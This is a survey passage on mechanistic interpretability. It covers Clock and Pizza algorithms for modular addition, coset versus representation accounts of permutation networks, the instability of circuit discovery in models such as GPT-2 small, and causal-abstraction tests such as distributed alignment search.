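Networks with a high attention rate tended to become Clocks, and those with a low rate became Pizzas. The switch came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than the attention, and that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Networks on both sides of the boundary scored 100% on held-out questions, so test scores did not reflect the change.

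The Clock and the Pizza are established descriptions of only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Among their one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% had embeddings close enough to circles to pass their filter. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left these networks for later study. The filter was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used similar methods.

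### The MLP layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues had checked the MLP layer's output on every input and confirmed that the layer doubles the midpoint's angle, but this check does not explain how hundreds of ReLU units together produce that result. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that the units approximate an integral, the area under a curve.

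In a transformer with constant attention, most units responded mainly to one frequency. Each had its own phase φ, which is the amount by which its wave is shifted. Its output weights also followed a wave, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. If there were infinitely many such units with evenly spread phases, their contributions would add up to

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

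where φ runs once around the circle. The Pizza's factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| then multiplies the result. A real network has finitely many units, and each one acts as a rectangle under the curve. Twelve evenly spaced units, one of them aligned with the input, would give 0.72 for the right answer instead of 0.67, and 24 would give 0.68. In the trained network, the actual error averaged between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency.

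Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those networks. The integral therefore describes many of these networks well, but not all.

It also led to a surprise. Although the network was supposed to be a Pizza, the Clock's formula fitted its logits better (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The reason was a second, weaker wave in most units, at twice the main frequency. This wave contributes a term proportional to

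−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

For 8 + 2 modulo 12, −cos(w(a−b)) is 1, so the term supports the right answer exactly where the Pizza gives no information. If the second wave were a third as strong as the main one, the logit of the right answer would vary between 0.33 and 0.71 instead of between 0 and 1. It would then depend much less on a − b, as in a Clock.

Zhong and colleagues had already noticed this term. Their Pizza network had three extra circles at double the main frequencies, which they called accompanying pizzas, and their formula for these matches the term. They thought the extra circles played no significant role in the final predictions, because the main circles alone could reach 99.7% accuracy. But accuracy was too coarse a measure to show how much the extra term changed the logits.

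### One abstract algorithm for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem itself lets us replace one large modulus with smaller ones that have no common factors. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 8 + 6 modulo 12 from two remainders. The sum leaves 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves 2 when divided by 4, which limits the answer to 2, 6 or 10, so it must be 2, the only number in both lists.

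Sets such as {2, 5, 8, 11} are called cosets. A prime modulus like 59 or 113 has no useful cosets because its only factors are 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at some frequency. At frequency 14 modulo 113, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so c − 16, c − 8, c, c + 8 and c + 16 form an approximate coset around the answer c. A unit with this frequency can respond to the whole set but cannot single out c. Units with another frequency respond to a different set around c, and adding the outputs from both frequencies favours c because both sets contain it.

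They also prove a result about how many frequencies this takes, assuming that units follow simple waves and frequencies are random. By their formula, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other by at least a tenth of its value when the modulus is 113, and 13 are enough when it is a million. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted.

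In networks with one to four layers, McCracken and colleagues replaced the units with fitted waves, and accuracy often stayed at 100%. They also trained networks modulo 66, which does have smaller factors, and these networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. These results are good evidence that many networks combine overlapping sets in this way. Because they fitted waves to units instead of embeddings, their method could also cover some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues filtered out.

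However, this description requires only that the network use a few frequencies and have units that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer. It does not specify how the network computes those responses from a and b. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Someone who knew only the shared method could not predict that a Pizza reduced to one circle fails when its inputs are opposite each other, while a Clock does not.

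They also could not explain why adding a trainable embedding or another layer to a one-layer network reduced the number of frequencies it used from about half the modulus to a handful.

### The dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over a harder task, in which the network has to combine two permutations into one. A permutation rearranges a row of objects, and the order in which two are applied matters. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then reversing the row gives CAB, while reversing first gives BCA. Permutations, like numbers under modular addition, form what mathematicians call a group. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine.

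In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of a group, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)).

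But the account fitted permutations less well than addition. In one of the networks for permutations of five objects, representations explained 99.9% of the variance in the embedding but only 59% in the logits. In four networks for addition modulo 113, they explained 95% to 98% of the variance in the logits.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks with the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Instead, most units tested whether the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, the set of permutations that put a particular object in a particular position.

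Suppose the first permutation moves object 1 to position j, and the second moves whatever is in position j′ to position 5. Object 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when j = j′. A unit can test this by giving the five positions the codes 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracting the code of j from the code of j′. If the difference is not zero, object 1 is not in position 5, and the network can lower the logits of all the answers that put it there. The results of this test for all 25 combinations of object and position determine the permutation.

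Every network also had at least two units for computing whether the combined permutation is odd, meaning it takes an odd number of swaps. It is odd when exactly one of the two permutations is odd, so this part of the task is XOR. The two units subtract the inputs in opposite orders, as in the difference network for XOR.

Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks. In 126 of them, removing the units that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution to every unit reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both contributions left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which makes sense if ReLU was discarding half of each comparison. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not predict this drop in loss.

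The scores in the two accounts are closely related. If ρ(a) is the matrix that rearranges five objects according to a, the trace of ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c⁻¹) is the number of objects that c and the right answer put in the same position. Counting shared cosets gives the same number. So the correlation between logits and traces that Chughtai and colleagues had offered as evidence cannot distinguish a network that multiplies matrices from one that compares positions.

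*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later tried to reconcile the two accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both describe individual units correctly but do not explain how the units combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out what the ReLU units compute. Stander and colleagues had required codes to cancel when positions match, but many sets of codes do this, and some would work badly.

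In the networks that fit Wu and colleagues' account, all 25 units in a group use the same five codes. If the units used unrelated codes, a wrong answer could give every unit a negative input, which ReLU would set to zero, so the error would go undetected. With shared codes, the differences between the codes of the misplaced objects add up to zero, so at least one is positive and activates a unit. The codes come from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the representation's matrices rearrange in the same way as the permutations rearrange the objects.

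This also explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The first needs only five vectors, and so 5² = 25 units, while the second needs ten vectors and 100 units.

Wu and colleagues checked their account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks. The proof guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, but nothing for about half. Many of the failures were informative, because those networks turned out not to share codes or to lack some of the units. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, though perhaps partly because its assumptions were overly cautious. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and got similar results. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak evidence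 for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks for every group. They rely on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations, and they tested no groups between modular addition and permutations.

### Wrong, incomplete or more abstract

Of the earlier accounts, the claim that networks for permutations multiply matrices is the most likely to be wrong, because Stander and colleagues looked for that step and could not find it. The coset account is incomplete. Its claims about individual units held in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, but those claims don't explain how the units combine.

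The Clock is probably the right description of networks with ordinary attention, but not of every network that adds on a circle. Much of the original evidence for it could not rule out a Pizza, because both algorithms use circles at a few frequencies and fail without those frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the Clock's formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits, but the same formula explained 98% in the constant-attention network that Yip and colleagues studied. Researchers had no reason to check how logits depend on a − b until the Pizza was proposed.

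The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes the networks more abstractly, so it is compatible with either the Clock or the Pizza. All three belong to Marr's algorithmic level, which allows descriptions at different levels of detail. Which one we need depends on the question. The abstract account is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will use, but to predict its mistakes after damage to one circle, we need to know whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza.

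## Finding the part of the network that does the task

Language models are far too large to analyse as completely as the networks trained on modular addition, so researchers usually pick one task and look for the parts of the model that carry it out. They call these parts a circuit and the search circuit discovery. Finding a circuit shows where in the model the task is done, but researchers must still work out how the parts do it.

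The usual example is indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Much of the research on IOI uses GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers.

### Circuit discovery step by step

Researchers first pair each prompt with another that differs as little as possible but has a different answer. For example, changing "John gave a drink to" to "Mary gave a drink to" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Comparing the two prompts then excludes everything they share, such as their grammar.

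Researchers then represent the model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), the graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

They then score the nodes or edges with interchange interventions, usually called activation patching in this field. They run the model on the original prompt, then on its partner, saving the activations from the second run. Finally, they run the original prompt again with one part's activation replaced by the saved one. If the logit of "Mary" is normally 3 higher than that of "John" but only 1 higher after the replacement, the part has an effect of 2.

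Patching every part separately takes a long time. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is faster because it estimates all the effects together. As Li and Subramani explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it multiplies the change in a part's activation by the gradient of the output, averaged over several points between the two prompts. Averaging matters because the gradient can change between those points. For example, if patching moves an activation a from −1 to 1, ReLU(a) rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so using that gradient alone would give an estimate of zero. The average gradient between −1 and 1 is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in a gives the correct effect of 1.

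The last step is to select the circuit. With EAP-IG, researchers keep the highest-scoring parts. Another method, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and tests the edges one by one, removing an edge if the model's output stays within a chosen KL divergence of the original without it. Each removal can change how much the next edge matters, so small early differences can lead to a different circuit.

### Error, sufficiency and necessity

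To test a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it with activations from the partner prompts and see whether the model still does the task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define the usual measures. Let E be the set of all edges and C the circuit:

- Circuit error is the average KL divergence between the output of the whole model and the output with only C intact. (They call this measure faithfulness, although a lower value is better.)
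- Sufficiency is the model's accuracy with only C intact.
- Necessity is tested the other way round, by patching C and leaving the rest of E intact. If the circuit is necessary, accuracy should collapse.

A circuit for IOI is sufficient if it still produces "Mary" when the rest of GPT-2 small receives activations from the prompt whose answer is "John". But it may not be necessary. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues mapped a circuit for this task and found backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed.

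Accuracy can also fall simply because the model has lost a lot of its parts. Li and Subramani correct for this by removing a random set of parts with the same size and mix of types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the model scores 90% intact, 75% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5.

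### Different words, different circuits

Other circuits may pass these tests too. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should then predict the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three separate samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

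In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had on average only 39% of their combined edges in common, and two from different bands had 37%. Nearly all of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore also appeared when the researchers repeated the search with similar words. A researcher with just one circuit for rare words and one for common words might mistake that difference for evidence that the model copies them in different ways.

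They then took the edges common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition's own words and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other words was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original words. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The estimate for the smallest model was too unstable to use.

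To check that such tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first symbol. In six of these transformers, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. In those six, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

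A circuit's score also depends on how strictly the test isolates it. A strict test leaves only the circuit's own edges intact. A looser test, common in this research, leaves intact every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions scored about 12% on the strict test and 97% on the looser one. The high score came mostly from connections that ACDC had not selected.

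### Different settings, different explanations

Mahale varied the analysis while keeping the task and model fixed, using IOI in GPT-2 small. The motive was legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst would find a different one.

Seven choices varied: the scoring method, the type of ablation, the partner prompts, the measure of success, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed, which determined which prompts were sampled. All the options came from published software. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then generated a short statement of whether each circuit lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse,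 moderate or distributed in size.

Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different statements about where the behaviour was located 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) placed it in a distributed set of parts in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in a sparse set in the late layers. The measure of success was the most influential of the seven choices, but agreeing on it would reduce the disagreement only to 59%.

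Much of this disagreement comes from size, since the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, and looked only at which layers they were in, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about where IOI happens, but not enough for two analysts to count on getting the same answer. The result covers one model and one task, and a planned repeat on a Pythia model had not been run when the paper appeared.

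### Are differing circuits interchangeable?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are alternative samples of a single mechanism. If several routes through a model do the same job, ACDC has to keep some and drop others, and slight differences between inputs can determine which it keeps. Their main evidence is that circuits from separate samples of the same band scored almost exactly as well on each other's test data as on their own. The model's internal states also seem interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, transplanting activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another made the model output the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time.

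Mahale objects that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Two IOI circuits agreed on 60% of examples, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong, but this is about what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 80% of examples, independently of each other, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. They agree on 68% of examples, but κ is zero because it measures agreement beyond chance. For the IOI circuits, κ was 0.015.

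The copying circuits agreed more often, on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model, but this doesn't answer the objection because they were also more accurate. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples. Accuracy also doesn't always carry over equally well in both directions. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the rarer words scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the common words scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The transplanted activations are evidence that the model treats the two kinds of word alike, but they don't show that two extracted circuits do the same thing.

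Some of Mahale's evidence comes from circuits that can't do the task, and these can't show whether working circuits are interchangeable. A third of the IOI circuits had just ten edges, and accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes, about what guessing between two names would give. However, κ stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%, so poor circuits cannot fully explain the low κ.

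Each conclusion may hold for its own case. One study used a single method, with settings chosen to preserve most of the accuracy, and changed only the words, while the other changed the method. Computing κ for the copying circuits would make the two results much easier to compare.

### Heads are too coarse, neurons too fine

A circuit might also be reliable without revealing anything specific about its task. Li and Subramani looked for circuits in five models with two to four billion weights, on six tasks including IOI, addition and science questions. For each task, they took 1,000 examples, found the highest-scoring 10% of parts for each example, and defined the circuit as the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual MLP units, or neurons.

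They measured consistency as the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed the task's own circuit, then the other tasks' circuits, and compared the losses in accuracy. The table also includes their results with relevance patching, an alternative to EAP-IG.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
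| Consistency (median) | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, removing the heads and MLP layers selected for another task did almost as much damage as removing those selected for the task itself. The makeup of the circuits helps explain this. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, has only 234 heads and MLP layers, so each example's circuit holds about 23 of them. Nearly all the parts in its task circuits were MLP layers, and losing so many would harm any task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP layers.

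Removing a task's neurons usually hurt that task far more than the others, but removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Few of the neurons selected for one example of a task were selected again for most of its other examples. Features that another network had extracted from the activations of Gemma 2 2B gave about the same results as neurons.

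The circuit found also depended heavily on the scoring method. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more in their attention heads and MLP layers (0.56, where 1 means identical) than the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task (0.23).

### Separate groups of neurons that each change the answer

Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation in tiny networks and showed that several can pass the same tests. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for something similar in ordinary language models, using two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" A model that stops after the first step answers "France" instead of "Paris".

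For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("France"). Across three models with one to two billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer, so someone who had found only one of them could have presented it as the part responsible.

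Such alternatives were more common when the model's preference for the right answer was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the data. These subsets change the answer but may not encode "France". Activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the model.

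An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how ablation can mislead us about what neurons do. Setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals also had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values every time. The model needed a constant signal from them, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

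### Guarantees against changes in the examples

One remedy for circuits that vary with the examples is to keep only the parts that stay the same. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete examples at random, run any discovery method on the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a part in the circuit if more than a chosen share τ of the runs select it, exclude it if more than τ omit it, and otherwise leave it undecided.

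This voting comes with a mathematical guarantee. If each run deletes each example with probability p, the decisions hold after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. Four altered examples would all be missing from 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the runs, and those runs cannot change. At most 34% of the votes can switch, so a part with over 90% support keeps a majority. Deleting 90% of the examples in each run matters because with p = 0.5 the same threshold would guarantee nothing.

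On tasks such as IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues report circuits with up to 80% fewer edges and the same or better accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues gained about five percentage points of accuracy by keeping the edges that most of their repeated runs had selected. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. Using another type of ablation or measure of success could still produce a different circuit, and a stable circuit may have an equally good alternative elsewhere in the model.

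Mahale proposes that analysts list all the settings they could defend, and file a statement only if a large enough share of those settings, such as 80%, led to it. The IOI statements would fail this criterion, because 41% of the settings led to them.

### Narrower claims

The other remedy is to make a weaker claim, such as "some set of at most three heads is enough to carry the answer". A recent preprint, *Same behavior, different mechanism* by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), studies claims of this form. To test a set, the researchers replace its activations with those from a partner prompt and count how often the model switches to the partner's answer. The set counts as sufficient if the model switches more often than a threshold, such as 90% of the time. The claim allows for other sets that work equally well.

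Even by this simple measure, networks with the same behaviour differ. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to read a sequence one symbol at a time and report whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were perfectly accurate. At a 90% threshold, ten of them needed two of their six hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. On IOI, five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed all needed two heads at that threshold, but at 95% some needed two and others three.

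These counts are sensitive to the threshold, because a small difference in success rate, such as 89.9% instead of 90.1%, can decide whether a set of heads passes at 90%. In one language model, the number of heads needed at 95% rose from two to three and then returned to two during training, while accuracy on the task hardly changed. A difference of one head is therefore weak evidence of a different algorithm.

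How many interventions a claim requires depends on what He and colleagues call its information distance. Imagine the mechanism most similar to the real one for which the claim would be false. The information distance, D, is how much a single trial of the best available experiment reveals, on average, about which of the two is present. An experimenter who accepts a probability α of endorsing a false claim needs on average at least

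ln(1/α) / D

trials. Suppose a particular set of heads really succeeds 95% of the time, and the claim is that it succeeds more than 90% of the time. With α = 0.05, the minimum is about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, it is about 5,200, because a rate of 91% is so hard to tell from 90%. And if the experiment would look identical under both mechanisms, D is zero and no number of trials is enough. This is the position of someone who tries to distinguish two networks for XOR using only inputs on which they agree.

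The usual shortcut is to estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim that it meets a threshold if the estimate does. With 100 prompts, this method accepted the claim 38% of the time when the true rate missed the threshold by half a percentage point. The preprint's procedure accepted no such false claims in 3,600 attempts.

He and colleagues then applied the procedure to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, on IOI, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. It certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. A pilot experiment had already suggested that the claims were true, and many of them concerned the same model and task at different thresholds, so the success rate is less remarkable than it sounds. More impressively, the researchers had predicted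 how many interventions each claim would need, and 89% of the actual numbers fell within the predicted range.

Proving that no smaller set of heads would do takes much more computation than finding one set that works, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, combining the two kinds of result gave the exact minimum number of heads. For recalling capitals, it was two heads in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, and three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family. These results show how many heads have to carry the answer at the last word of the prompt, but not how the model worked the answer out.

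## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network's internal states

Researchers can start with an algorithm that might solve the task, rather than with a circuit, and check whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables. This check is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm abstracts a network if we can match each variable to a part of the network's internal state so that changing the variable and changing the matching part always have the same effect on the output.

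A proposed algorithm can be tested by swapping activations between inputs, as in circuit discovery. Here, however, the algorithm predicts the network's exact output after each swap, so a different output would count against the algorithm.

### One swap, step by step

The sum network for XOR computes ReLU(x+y) − 2·ReLU(x+y−1). An output above 0.5 counts as 1, and any other output counts as 0. A plausible algorithm has two variables: OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND, which is 1 if both are. The answer is 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0. The hypothesis to test is that OR corresponds to the first hidden unit and AND to the second.

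A swap needs a base input, which the network is processing, and a source input, which supplies the replacement value. Suppose the base is (0,1), the source is (1,1), and we swap the value of AND.

1. In the algorithm, the base gives OR = 1 and AND = 0, so the answer is 1. The source gives AND = 1. With that value in place of the base's own, the answer becomes 0.
2. In the network, the base gives activations of 1 and 0. The source's second activation is 1. With that value in place of the base's own, the output is 1 − 2×1 = −1, which we read as 0.

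The two agree. None of the four inputs produces activations of 1 and 1 together, so the swap tests the network in a state it does not reach on its own.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (base–source pairs with the same output after the swap) / (all base–source pairs)

Four inputs make 16 pairs. The sum network agrees with the algorithm on all 16, whether we swap OR or AND, so the IIA is 1 for both variables.

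Other proposals fail this test. For example, because the first hidden unit computes x+y, we might suppose that the network stores the number of ones there and answers 1 if the count is exactly 1. With the same base and source, swapping in the source's count changes it to 2, so the algorithm answers 0. But the network outputs 2 − 0 = 2, which we read as 1. This proposal correctly predicts the network's answer for only 11 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.69.

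The counting algorithm does pass if we match the count to both hidden units together, because swapping the whole layer makes the network give the source input's answer. Any algorithm with a single variable that determines the answer would pass for the same reason. A perfect score therefore means more when the algorithm has several variables in separate places. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own part of the network, with no overlaps.

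### Distributed alignment search

Networks often store a feature as a direction across many units, so swapping whole units can miss it. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find these directions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes DAS as a gradient-based search over linear subspaces of the activation space, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

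Suppose two units have activations (3, 1) on the base input and (2, 4) on the source input, and the network stores a variable in their sum. To swap only that variable, we change the base's sum from 4 to 6 and keep its difference at 2, which gives (4, 2). Neither unit ends up with the value it had on the source input.

Researchers can use DAS without knowing in advance that the sum is the right quantity. DAS starts with a rotation of the activation space, swaps one or more of the rotated coordinates, rotates back, and lets the network finish its calculation. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers report the IIA on pairs they did not use in the search, as a degree of match rather than a pass or fail result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits work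 from 2023 with extending the method to large language models.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the map between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal states that makes the algorithm fit best. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) could therefore mean that the network follows the algorithm, or that the search had enough freedom to find a good fit even if it doesn't.

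### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

A high score would be stronger evidence that the network had learned the proposed algorithm if no other algorithm could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was the case by training networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They tested both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network.

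Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units that had learned XOR from slightly noisy inputs. They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that gave perfect answers. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates.

One unit can have several readings, because its activation is a number and the researcher must choose the cut-off above which it counts as 1. In the sum network, ReLU(x+y) is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so it is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5. A reading is consistent only if each later unit's value follows from the values before it, which rules some readings out. With the higher cut-off, both hidden units would be 0 for (0,0) and for (0,1), although these inputs need different answers. The 85 circuits in the trained network still had an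 average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms and tested only two candidates. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which are ways of matching variables to units that have an IIA of 1 and are not redundant variants of another mapping. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test could not distinguish between them or locate either one in the network.

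These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, which use only six sets of cut-offs. The four readings that share a set give every unit the same value on every input. They differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that no input produces. An interchange intervention can create some of those combinations, so it could rule out some of the readings.

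The same network matched four of the 56 XOR formulas tested, but two of the four are the same formula with its labels reversed. One requires "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1" to be true, and the other requires "neither input is 1" and "both inputs are 1" to be false. Real ambiguity remains after discounting such cases, because the six sets of cut-offs imply different computations in the middle units, and "at least one input is 1" could be in either of two units.

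As the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

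Méloux and colleagues kept the hidden layers at three units and trained networks on one to six logic gates in parallel. The number fell significantly as the gates increased from one to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each. This is encouraging for language models, which learn a great many tasks, but language models are also far larger, and the experiment did not vary size and number of tasks together.

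Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a very low loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

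XOR has only four distinct inputs, so it offers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A language model can process endless different prompts, and explanations that fit XOR equally well might differ in how well they fit a richer task. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears needs to show why. It does not seem to disappear for circuits, at least, since the circuits found for indirect object identification vary considerably with the settings of the search.

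### Maps that do the work themselves

A rotation is a fairly simple map, but the general definition of causal abstraction does not require a simple one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. Besides a network that solves the task, the proof needs four conditions:

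- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

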